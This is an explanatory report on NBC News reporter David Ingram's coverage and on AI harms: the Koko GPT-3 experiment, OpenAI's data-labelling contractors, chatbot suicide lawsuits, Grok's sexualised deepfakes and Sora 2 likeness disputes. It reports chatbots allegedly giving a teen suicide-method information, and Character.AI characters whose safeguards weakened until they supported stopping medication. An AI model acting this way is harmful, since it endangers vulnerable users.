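# David Ingram's NBC News reporting on AI companies and AI harms

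## Who David Ingram is and how he reports

David Ingram is a technology reporter for NBC News, the news division of the American broadcaster NBC. He works from San Francisco and joined in July 2018, after about seven years at the news agency Reuters. He covers the technology industry, including companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Whether he has ever given his own view on the dangers of AI is a separate question from what he has covered. This report draws on descriptions of his NBC News articles by other outlets, scholars or official bodies, not on the articles themselves.

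Another David Ingram has worked for the same company. Auburn University's *MSNBC's David Ingram* (2015) profiles an overnight producer in New York who won an Emmy for his part in NBC News's coverage of the aftermath of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The reporter did not share in that Emmy, because he was working for Reuters in Washington at the time of the bombing.

### Career

Ingram covered politics and law before technology. He reported on North Carolina politics and government for the Winston-Salem Journal and The Charlotte Observer, and on Congress for Legal Times, a Washington publication for lawyers. Reuters hired him in 2011 to write about lobbying and legal affairs in Washington, where he spent two years as its Justice Department correspondent. In 2014 he transferred to New York, where he covered breaking legal news and then white-collar crime.

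Most of this comes from a staff memo by Jonathan Weber, then Reuters's global technology editor, printed by the trade site Talking Biz News (Roush (2017), in *Reuters names Ingram its Facebook reporter*). Weber credits Ingram with breaking the news of the BP oil spill settlement and calls him "a major force" in the agency's coverage of the corruption scandal at FIFA, football's world governing body. Because such memos are written to congratulate people, they are good evidence for dates and beats but weaker evidence for how much one reporter contributed to a large story.

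The memo announced that in March 2017 Ingram would switch to covering social media, especially Facebook, from San Francisco. Weber argued that the job mattered because Facebook, with 1.8 billion users, had become "something of a nation-state in itself", and because social media was changing business, politics and culture together. He expected Ingram to work with the agency's legal and cybersecurity reporters as well as its technology team.

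Ingram held the post for a little over a year. By the time he left, he was also writing about Twitter and Snapchat, according to the hiring memo from David Firestone, managing editor of NBC News Digital (Roush, 2018, *NBC News hires Ingram as tech reporter*). He started at NBC News on July 9, 2018, reporting to its senior technology editor, Jason Abbruzzese.

The legal background shows in the stories he wrote for Reuters. Insurance Journal's *Articles by David Ingram* lists a number of them:

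- Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to lawmakers about Facebook users' data, and the business risk to Facebook from new European privacy rules
- talks between Uber and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car unit, about using Waymo's technology on Uber's service
- a Massachusetts plan to charge ride-hailing companies five cents a trip
- the engineer whom Google fired over a memo that put the industry's gender gap down partly to biology
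- a Manhattan prosecutor's complaint about "siloing" inside General Motors

Several of these stories start from a hearing, a new rule or a prosecutor's statement, which legal reporters learn to watch for. But an insurance trade publication chose the list, and insurers care about liability and regulation, so the list probably overstates how much of his work was of this kind.

### How he finds sources

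Besides public events, Ingram described another part of his method in 2020 on *Coffee with a Journalist*, a podcast produced by OnePitch in which the company's co-founder Beck Bamberger interviews reporters about their work. The episode also covered the state of Ingram's inbox and how long he takes to investigate and write a story.

When Bamberger asked whether press officers tend to block him, Ingram said they sometimes do, especially when he contacts a company's employees "outside the official channels", a practice he said everyone knows about. Those employees can answer his message, ignore it or hand it to the communications department. In the excerpt printed in *How one tech reporter uses anonymous sources* (Roush, 2020), he gave an example of an employee doing the last of these, without naming the person. He had written to someone who had helped him on earlier stories, and the person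 replied that they were not the right contact but thought they knew someone who was. Ingram was pleased and offered to have his details passed along or to make the call himself. About an hour later, the company's press staff emailed him.

He said he did not hold this against press officers, who were "doing their job", provided they understood that he was doing his.

Reporters go around the press office because it speaks for the company, while an employee may know about a decision or failure that the company has not announced. An employee who talks without permission may be fired and will often want anonymity, which leaves readers unable to judge how much the source knew or whether they hold a grudge. A reporter can reduce that problem by finding documents or a second person with direct knowledge. The printed exchange covers how Ingram reaches people, but not how he checks what they tell him.

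The interview also dates from April 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and does not discuss AI companies in particular. It is reasonable to guess that he approaches their employees the same way, but the interview does not establish that. A short search found no later interview or broadcast appearance in which he discusses AI, though one may well exist.

### What counts as a stated position

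Here, a stated position means a view that Ingram expresses as his own, as opposed to one he reports from a source. In the podcast, he gives a clear example on a small matter when he says, in the first person, that press officers who intercept his messages are doing their job and that he does not take it personally.

A reporter who writes about the working conditions of people who train chatbots, or about deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images and recordings that convincingly show someone doing or saying something they didn't), has only judged the subject newsworthy. Even that judgement may be an editor's, because editors assign stories too. A long run of articles on harm could reflect a reporter's worries about a technology, but it could equally reflect a beat where most of the news is about harm.

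Quoting a critic also doesn't show that Ingram agrees with them. When he reported that a prosecutor blamed siloing at General Motors, he was reporting the prosecutor's view. A reporter has some influence through choosing whom to quote and how high in the story to put them. A reader with the full run of articles could look for a lean in those choices, but any lean they found would still be their own inference.

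It is harder to tell whether an unattributed judgement in a news story counts as the reporter's own position. One of the Reuters articles with Ingram's name on it opens with the assessment that Facebook "faces substantial business risks" from European privacy law. This is a forecast about a company's business, and either a supporter or an opponent of the law could have written it. To state a position on AI risk, Ingram himself would have to say how dangerous he thinks the technology is, or what companies and governments ought to do about it.

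### The Bluesky remark

An October 2025 post on the social network Bluesky, attributed to Ingram, described ChatGPT as "taking notes on a criminal conspiracy (allegedly)". Both the wording and the attribution are unconfirmed. If the post is genuine, it is a joke about an arrest over the Palisades Fire, which burned part of Los Angeles in January 2025, and it is easier to misread than a plain statement.

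According to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Arrested on Federal Criminal Complaint*, the suspect was Jonathan Rinderknecht, a 29-year-old former resident of Pacific Palisades, who was charged with destruction of property by means of fire. Prosecutors said he had used ChatGPT before and after setting the fire. Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025) reported that, as the complaint alleged, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT during his 911 calls whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes. ChatGPT answered yes and explained why.

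The phrase appears to come from *The Wire*, the TV drama about the Baltimore drug trade. In the third season, a gang meets under formal rules of order, and a junior member takes minutes. His boss, Stringer Bell, asks him, "is you taking notes on a criminal… conspiracy?" The legal news site Above the Law has quoted the same scene in discussing a tax case about a business that kept no records of its payouts. In the Bluesky version, ChatGPT is the one taking notes. The allusion also explains the word "conspiracy", which would otherwise be odd because the announced charge was arson by one man.

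This could be read as a warning that what people confide in chatbots can end up in court. That happened at Rinderknecht's first trial, in June 2026, when prosecutors used his ChatGPT logs alongside phone location data, camera footage and witnesses, TechSpot (2026) reported. The logs included a request for an image of a burning city and the question "why am I so angry all the time?" The jury split 10–2 in favour of the defence.

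But the post contains no judgment about whether any of this is bad. Someone could have written it because they were alarmed about the privacy of chatbot conversations, were glad that the police had the logs, or simply liked the television programme. It is not a stated position on AI risk, because it includes no view on how dangerous AI is or what anyone should do about it.

The "(allegedly)" was accurate in October 2025, when there had been only a complaint and an arrest, but it is now out of date. *Palisades Fire Suspect Found Guilty of Starting Deadly Blaze After Retrial* (Yee, 2026) reported that a second jury convicted Rinderknecht on November 20, 2026. The jury found him guilty of arson for starting the blaze that later became the Palisades Fire and killed 12 people, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson* (2026).

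## Chatbot users and the workers who train chatbots

In 2023 NBC News reported on Koko, a mental health service that had tested a language model on its users, and on contractors paid by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to help train its models. Ingram wrote the report on the contractors. A search found no independent account naming the Koko report's author, so it is unconfirmed whether he wrote that one too.

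### The Koko experiment

Koko is a nonprofit service where people post anonymously about their troubles and other users reply with encouragement. In October 2022, it began offering those helpers draft replies from GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model. About 4,000 people received replies written at least partly by the model. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023 and drew widespread criticism. Some coverage mistakenly called the model ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not release until the end of November 2022.

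*Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the test worked on the chat platform Discord:

1. Someone posted a request for help, and Koko passed it anonymously to another user who was willing to reply.
2. That helper chose between writing a reply alone and writing one "With Koko".
3. If the helper chose "With Koko", GPT-3 drafted a reply. Koko had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to respond positively to messages about mental health.
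4. The helper sent the draft, edited it or threw it away.
5. The recipient saw any reply that the helper sent, with a note that it was "written in collaboration with Kokobot".

People asking for help never chatted with GPT-3 directly. Koko offered helpers the option to use it on 30,000 posts, and they accepted about half the time. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* instead gives 30,000 as the number of AI-assisted messages sent, which may be a misreading of the same figure.

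Morris tweeted that users rated the AI-assisted messages "significantly higher" than messages people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. But the comparison wasn't controlled. Helpers chose when to use the bot, so they may have saved it for easier posts, and recipients may have liked getting a faster answer. Some better evidence also favors AI-assisted messages. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*, the computer scientist Tim Althoff and colleagues had peer supporters write messages with help from an empathetic chatbot. Nearly half the recipients preferred those messages to ones written by people alone, and rated them 20 percent more empathetic.

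It is less clear what Koko's users knew. Morris had also written on Twitter that the approach stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". Many readers took this to mean that recipients did not know this at first. Morris then told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team, that Koko had explained the feature when users signed up, and that every AI-assisted reply carried the note. New Scientist had to update *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include his clarification.

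The helpers may not have fully understood the test either. Kokobot had long suggested simple openings to them, such as "I've been there". Graber-Stiehl (2023) reported in Nature that the longer suggestions during the test came with the line "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond." Helpers did not know that GPT-3 had written them. A helper could therefore know that a bot was involved without realising that a model now composed whole replies in place of stock phrases.

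Morris's most quoted finding is much weaker if his later explanation is right. The DeepLearning.AI article describes it as a change in users' ratings after they learned of the machine's role. According to his later account, it was an impression among Koko's staff, who thought the messages "felt kind of sterile" and ended the test after a few days.

Koko had withheld information from users before. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* describes a 2016 test in which Koko's bot retrieved replies that people had written earlier and presented them as its own ideas. The test covered 37,169 people who signed up over about a month, all of whom had accepted a user agreement on how Koko might use their data for research.

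### Informed consent and the rules for private companies

Informed consent means agreeing to take part in something after learning what it involves. In a research study, that normally includes the possible harms and benefits. The note on Koko's replies disclosed that a bot had helped, but recipients read it only when the reply arrived, too late to decline. The note also did not reveal that Koko was running a test.

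The psychiatrist John Torous, who heads digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside the normal standard of care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose what you're doing", because people looking for this kind of support are vulnerable. He added that helpers on services like Koko lack training, and that using AI makes the problem worse. The psychologist John Grohol was harsher, writing in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (2023) that Morris and Koko seemed to have let technology and good intentions get ahead of ethics "for the second time".

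Morris replied that the test was exempt from consent requirements because participants opted in, their identities were anonymous and a person evaluated each response before sending it. But the clearest opt-in was pressing "With Koko", which was the helper's choice and not that of the person asking for help. Anonymity protects people's privacy, but it doesn't protect them from bad advice. The human check is his best point, though it depended on untrained volunteers who replied in under a minute. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* similarly warns that the trained coaches who review AI-suggested responses at Sonar, a service for students, may over time approve them without enough independent judgement.

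Whether Koko broke any research rule is a separate matter. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, applies to studies that a federal agency conducts or funds. It usually requires researchers to get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects the people being studied. Many universities hold all their studies to the same standard. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for clinical tests of products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices, and those rules also apply to private companies.

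A company that takes no federal money and is not testing a regulated product can generally try a new feature on its customers without IRB review. Some states set stricter rules, and consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving customers. Gizmodo reported that Koko neither needed nor received IRB approval.

That is a stronger defence than the one Morris gave. The Common Rule exempts certain low-risk studies, so exemption matters only where the rule applies. The closest fit for Koko would probably be the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments, which covers only adults who agree beforehand. Koko's website said most people who had used its services were adolescents.

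Other companies have gone through formal review. Woebot, which makes a mental health chatbot, got IRB approval in June 2023 to test a version with generative AI, and obtained informed consent from every participant, according to *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. An outside IRB exempted *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, a 2026 study of a commercial app called Mental, because the researchers only analysed existing data with the identities removed.

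Morris conceded that working outside the IRB process involves a tradeoff, and said the industry should discuss it. He also said he had posted on Twitter to be transparent. Torous complained in the same article that digital health companies tend not to publish their failed experiments, and the reaction to Koko may have given them another reason to keep quiet.

Nearly everything public about the test comes from Morris. His statements establish that it happened and roughly how it worked, but they cannot show whether the replies helped or harmed anyone.

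### The contractors who trained OpenAI's models

Upcarta, a site that collects reading recommendations, lists Ingram's *The AI revolution is powered by these contractors making $15 an hour*, dated May 6, 2023. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni recommended it as an "amazing article".

TechSpot reported that NBC News interviewed two OpenAI contractors, who received no benefits. Alexej Savreux, a 34-year-old in Kansas City, earned "$15 per hour and up", and the money had helped him out of homelessness. Jatin Kumar, a computer science graduate in Texas, saw the work as a chance to watch generative AI evolve and help make it more useful.

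Savreux called himself and his colleagues "grunt workers" in the part of the interview that Gizmodo quoted and the UCLA Faculty Association's *And then there is this* (2023) reprinted. He argued that a company could hire all the researchers it liked, but "without labelers, you have no ChatGPT."

Workers who train chatbots do data labelling, which means tagging, writing or ranking examples for an AI system to learn from. A labeller might mark a passage as violent, write an example answer to a question, or pick the better of two answers. OpenAI described such work in *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a model that answered questions by searching the web. Contractors took about 15 minutes on average to demonstrate answering a question, and about 10 to compare two answers.

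A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge amount of it. Developers then train it on the demonstrations so that it imitates good answers. They use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that labellers prefer.

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot, "My rent will be three days late. What should I do?" The chatbot has two candidate answers:

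- **Answer A:** "Rent is a regular payment for the use of a home."
- **Answer B:** "Tell your landlord now, say when you will pay, and check your lease for a late fee."

A labeller prefers B. A common formula for the reward model's prediction of that choice is:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

If both answers start with a score of 0, the predicted probability is 50 percent. Training raises B's score and lowers A's. Once B scores 1 and A scores −1, the probability is about 88 percent.

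The developer then uses these scores to adjust the chatbot, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In an invented example, the chatbot used to give answer A 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent, and A scores −1 while B scores 1. In the simplest version, with the penalty's weight set to 1, the ideal adjustment multiplies each old probability by e^score and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, that gives 0.6 × e^−1 ≈ 0.22 for A and 0.4 × e^1 ≈ 1.09 for B, so the chatbot would now give answer B about 83 percent of the time. A preference that a labeller expressed once can thus change what users see. The reward model can also score answers to questions that no labeller ever read, so a fairly small workforce can influence millions of conversations.

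The workforce that trains a chatbot can be very small. OpenAI trained WebGPT on data from 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half of it. Pairs of labellers agreed on 73 percent of comparisons, counting a neutral answer against a firm one as half an agreement.

Savreux was right that this work matters, but "nothing" is an exaggeration, because GPT-3 could already write fluent text after training only on unlabelled text. Labelling did a lot to turn that ability into a chatbot that answers users' questions. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at New York University, was more balanced in a Bloomberg article quoted in FlowingData's *Manual data labeling behind the AI* (2023), crediting both the text of the internet and "all of this labeled data that these labelers create".

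### Pay in the United States and Kenya

Four months before Ingram's article, Perrigo (2023) reported in Time, in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, that labellers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for work that helped make ChatGPT less toxic. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company, and had to read graphic descriptions of violence and abuse. Some said the work caused them lasting psychological harm.

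The American contractors earned at least seven times as much per hour. Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour* also made this comparison and noted that $15 was little more than the minimum wage in some states. The minimum in 2023 was $12 in Missouri, where Savreux lived, and $7.25 in Texas. Contractors also pay the share of payroll taxes that an employer would otherwise cover, so they keep less of the $15 than an employee would.

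Living costs are much lower in Nairobi than in Kansas City, which narrows the gap in what the workers' hourly wages would buy. But the Kenyan workers also read far more disturbing material and worked for OpenAI through an outsourcing company, and a higher wage would have fixed only some of their complaints.

Two interviews can show that OpenAI used American contractors on these terms and what the work meant to those two people, but not what most contractors earned, how many hours they got or whether they were content. TechSpot says that OpenAI had hired more than 1,000 remote contractors in the United States, Latin America and Eastern Europe, so two people are a tiny sample. Pay also varied between projects. OpenAI paid contractors $20 an hour, before fees and taxes, to play Minecraft for *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), a project that trained a model on recorded play.

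### Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

Koko put a person between the model and the recipient, but many people now turn directly to a chatbot for support. About three in ten Americans aged 18 to 29 had asked one for mental or emotional health advice in the past year, according to a poll by the health research organisation KFF reported in WUSF's *Your new therapist* (2026). Nearly 60 percent of the adults who used a chatbot this way did not follow up with a human professional.

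In the best-known lawsuit, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, offered to help him write a note and drew him away from his family and friends, the Los Angeles Times reported in *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'*. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing the release of its GPT-4o model to compete with Google. OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines, but acknowledged that some safeguards may fail in longer conversations.

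Other parents have sued Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. One of those suits is over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. More wrongful death suits followed against both companies. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of hiding ChatGPT's risks from users, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. These cases are separate from Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

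None of these accounts names Ingram as a reporter on the lawsuits. News outlets seldom mention a rival's reporters, so he may still have covered the lawsuits for NBC News.

The complaints contain allegations, and a suicide can have many causes. Some direct evidence supports the narrower claim that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. For *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI on behalf of two consumer groups. The characters at first discouraged a pretend patient from abruptly stopping medication, but two eventually supported coming off antidepressants and supplied a plan for doing it. The test shows that this failure can happen, but it used only five characters and a made-up patient, so it doesn't show how often real users encounter the failure.

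Nobody has a good estimate of how many users chatbots harm. A Psychiatric Times (2025) review of harmful chatbot incidents described the evidence as "necessarily anecdotal" because there had been no systematic monitoring. Hengesbach and Winters cite an estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency each week. But ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, and some of them would be in crisis even if they didn't use it.

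Chatbots can also help users: in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers, symptoms improved about as much as studies report for ordinary outpatient treatment, according to the university's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The researchers still considered clinical oversight critical. Their result applies to a chatbot designed around established therapy practices, whereas the suits against OpenAI concern a general-purpose one.

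## Deepfakes, disputes at AI companies and AI regulation

A deepfake can harm someone who has never used the app that made it, unlike Koko's messages and ChatGPT's answers, which reached people who were using those services.

There is little evidence that Ingram himself has reported on deepfakes. In October 2025 a communication scholar apparently posted about speaking with him on the subject, and cited a poll about the use of people's voices and faces. Even if the post is genuine, it doesn't show that Ingram went on to publish an article about deepfakes.

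The word "deepfake" covers three wrongs that need different remedies:

- **Sexual images made without consent** harm the person shown, even when every viewer knows that the image is fake.
- **Deceptive election material** harms voters, who may act on something that never happened.
- **Unauthorised use of a likeness** takes away a person's control over their own face and voice, even if the result is neither sexual nor deceptive.

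An "AI-generated" label would remove much of the deception, but it wouldn't help a woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude of her. Consent can make a video of someone's likeness acceptable, but it doesn't prevent deception, because a politician who agreed to appear in a fake video could still mislead voters with it.

### Sexual images and Grok

According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*, pornography made up 96 percent of online deepfakes in 2019 and 98 percent in 2023, and 99 percent of the people targeted in it were women. Newer apps have since made other kinds of deepfakes much easier to produce, so pornography's share may have fallen even if the number of sexual images has grown.

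Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also made sexual fakes easier to create. On the social network X, which Musk has merged with xAI, a user could reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Cases surfaced in May 2025, and such requests became a trend in late December.

According to The Nation (2026), NBC News reported that users also asked for transparent underwear, "effectively making them nude". The Nation doesn't name the reporter, so it is unconfirmed whether Ingram worked on the story.

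Reuters counted 102 attempts to have Grok put women in bikinis during a ten-minute period on January 2, 2026. A separate analysis over 24 hours that week estimated that Grok was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. In a third analysis, of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December, 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. These figures are not counts of crimes, because the hourly estimate includes bikini pictures as well as nudes, and nobody can reliably tell a person's age from a picture.

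xAI restricted the feature in stages. On January 9 it stopped Grok's account on X from posting images for users who didn't pay, but they could still use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own website and app. On January 14 Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok ("Literally zero"), and xAI announced that X users could no longer have it put real people in revealing clothing. Verified users could still get such images after that, and Wired found in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

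Indicator cites a CNN report that the surge followed a meeting where Musk expressed frustration with the limits on Grok's image and video tools. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that staff loosened the limits because of what he said.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and had restored access by February 1. By March, Irish police had 244 open investigations, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated the country's privacy law.

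Victims have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court on January 15, as Baldocchi describes. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March over sexual images that a Grok user made from pictures of them.

Some plaintiffs argue that courts should treat such a system as an unsafe product. On this view, the harm can occur as soon as the system generates the image, so the company is liable for designing a system that would generate it. X put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. These positions are compatible, because users chose the victims and only xAI could make Grok refuse the requests.

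### Deceptive election material

We found no independent account that mentions Ingram in connection with election deepfakes. In the best-known American case, in January 2024, a message using a fake of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, claiming that voting would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump.

Less than two months later, Fortune (2024) reported on AI-made pictures of Trump surrounded by smiling Black people. Nobody had linked the pictures to Trump's campaign. Odd lighting and overly perfect details showed that they were fake, but image generators have since improved so much that voters can no longer rely on such clues.

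The Biden message gave people a false reason to stay at home. The pictures misrepresented who supported Trump, and that kind of deception is harder to legislate against because campaigns have long staged flattering photographs.

*Combatting deepfakes* (2024) argued that existing law might reach whoever made the Biden fake, but would leave the companies that supplied the tools untouched. It proposed three changes:

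1. The creator would clearly face both civil and criminal liability.
2. Victims could sue a company that negligently supplied the technology, for instance by failing to monitor how customers used it.
3. People could use deepfake tools only through a company's servers, where the company could check requests and trace malicious ones later.

Later events in the New Hampshire case partly support this argument. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. However, one supplier, the phone company that transmitted the calls, paid a $1 million penalty to settle with the commission.

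The third change would be the hardest to make because people already have deepfake software on their own computers, and no new rule can lead to the recall of every copy. The change would also put filmmakers and satirists under the same monitoring as fraudsters.

Free-speech advocates object to regulation of this kind more broadly. FIRE, a group that defends free expression, commissioned the research company Morning Consult to poll registered voters. FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics* reports that 45 percent of them were "extremely" or "very" concerned that officials could abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism. FIRE has a stake in that result, and more than half of the voters were less concerned. But the worry is reasonable, because the politicians who write such rules are often the people the fakes mock.

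### Likeness and OpenAI's Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, at the end of September 2025 along with a new video model, Sora 2. TIME (2025) reported that OpenAI promised users "you are in control of your likeness end-to-end".

That promise depended on a feature called "cameos". Users let the app scan their faces and passed a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera and not a photo or recording. The scan gave Sora the data it needed to put them in videos, and the check was also meant to confirm their consent before friends could use their likeness. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, told TIME it had bypassed the safeguards.

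Some people were glad to take part. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let users make videos of him, including ones in which he faced police over an invented hit-and-run and caused a scene on an aeroplane.

Sora's liveness check could not cover people who had died, and users made so many videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter Bernice King objected. OpenAI stopped them about two weeks after the launch. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that OpenAI said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should have the final say. The company invited estates to request that Sora not use a person's likeness.

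Living users of cameos therefore had to opt in, while the families of dead people had to opt out, which put the work on relatives who might first learn of the app from an insulting video. It was also unclear who counted as a historical figure, or whether OpenAI would decide each request separately.

Bernice King wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". This is a weak legal argument, because American law protects plenty of foolish speech. Her stronger point was that many states let heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's likeness, in some cases for up to 100 years. It is harder to say whether a free joke video on a company's app counts as commercial use, since the user may earn nothing from it while the company gains an audience.

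The Hollywood agencies Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, which represent many film stars, also objected and opted their clients out. United Talent called the app "exploitation, not innovation". Users had made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. OpenAI later agreed with Cranston, both agencies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to strengthen its protections for performers' voices and likenesses, according to *OpenAI Partners with Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA to Strengthen Sora 2 Guardrails*.

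None of these changes dealt with deception. WBUR (2025) described deepfake news interviews about SNAP benefits (federal food aid, or food stamps). Fox News at first covered some of them as real. If the person in such an interview is invented, the video uses no real person's likeness, so there is nobody to ask for consent. Only a label, or an editor who checks where the video came from, would help the viewer.

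### The poll on voice and likeness

The scholar appears to have cited a poll that Boston University designed and the polling company Ipsos ran online from August 22 to 25, 2025, about a month before Sora's release. It asked whether people agreed that individuals should have protection from "unauthorized use of their voice and visual likeness" in AI-made replicas. According to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84 percent agreed, most of them strongly, and 7 percent disagreed.

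Ipsos weighted the answers to match the American population by region, gender, age and education, and gave a credibility interval of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. The announcement gives no sample size, but an interval that wide usually implies about 800 to 1,000 people. Ninety percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans agreed, figures that the university called statistically indistinguishable.

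The respondents liked some remedies more than others:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Platforms should clearly label and watermark AI-generated content | 84% |
| Platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes, as they do copyrighted music | 81% |
| Platforms should offer a transparent way to appeal | 79% |
| People should have the right to license their voice and likeness for AI training | 75% |

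Susanna Lee, who worked on the survey, said people were more comfortable with protection from harm than with ownership rights. But the gap is modest, and the licensing statement also mentioned AI training, which some respondents may have disliked or not understood.

The main result is good evidence that Americans support the principle, but weaker evidence that they would support any particular law, because it is easy to agree that people deserve protection when the question mentions no drawbacks. The statement did not mention parody, news reports or people who have died, the cases that lawmakers and companies find difficult. People also tend to be more likely to support a position when a poll asks whether they agree with it than when they must choose between two positions.

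### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Research for this report found no independent account that names Ingram as having covered a dispute at an AI company. The most prominent such dispute of 2026 was Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded the company and gave it about $44 million.

Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission of developing AI for the good of humanity by adding a for-profit arm. Sam Altman and the other co-founders replied that Musk had known of the plans all along. On May 18 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

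The trial did not resolve whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and it could not have settled how dangerous AI is. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the case.

### Laws on intimate images and digital replicas

Nor does any independent account found tie Ingram to a particular AI bill. Two federal measures bear most directly on the harms described here.

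The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to post intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. That requirement was due to take effect in May 2026. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, co-sponsored the act.

The removal rule should help people whom other laws don't protect. The Nation wrote in January 2026 that victims had no way to make X delete the images its own app had created. Indicator cites an audit in which X consistently removed nonconsensual content after requests under copyright law. But copyright usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, so these requests work better for selfies than for photos taken by someone else.

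Indicator doubted that the act would cover bikini pictures, which made up much of what users asked Grok for. That doubt is well founded, because the act's definition of an intimate image depends on nudity or sexual conduct. The act also leaves victims to find and report each picture, while a rule for the companies that make image generators could prevent some of them from being made. Britain went further in January 2026 by bringing into force a law against creating such images with AI as well as sharing them.

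A short deadline leads cautious platforms to delete pictures before checking them, and so to remove some lawful speech. They risk a penalty for missing the deadline but usually only a complaint for wrongly deleting a picture. This is a better argument for letting users appeal than for having no deadline, since a fake nude can spread widely in two days.

The No Fakes Act, which covers likeness more generally, would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance and require platforms to take down unauthorised ones. Supporters can point to the Boston University poll and to the Sora dispute, in which performers and families had to rely on concessions that OpenAI could withdraw. Opponents worry that platforms would remove parody and commentary along with abuse. The bill has exceptions for both, but moderators handling thousands of complaints may not apply them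 carefully.

Klobuchar and senators from both parties introduced the bill in spring 2025, and it had not passed by that August. Government Technology describes it as an attempt to add to the protections in the Take It Down Act. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
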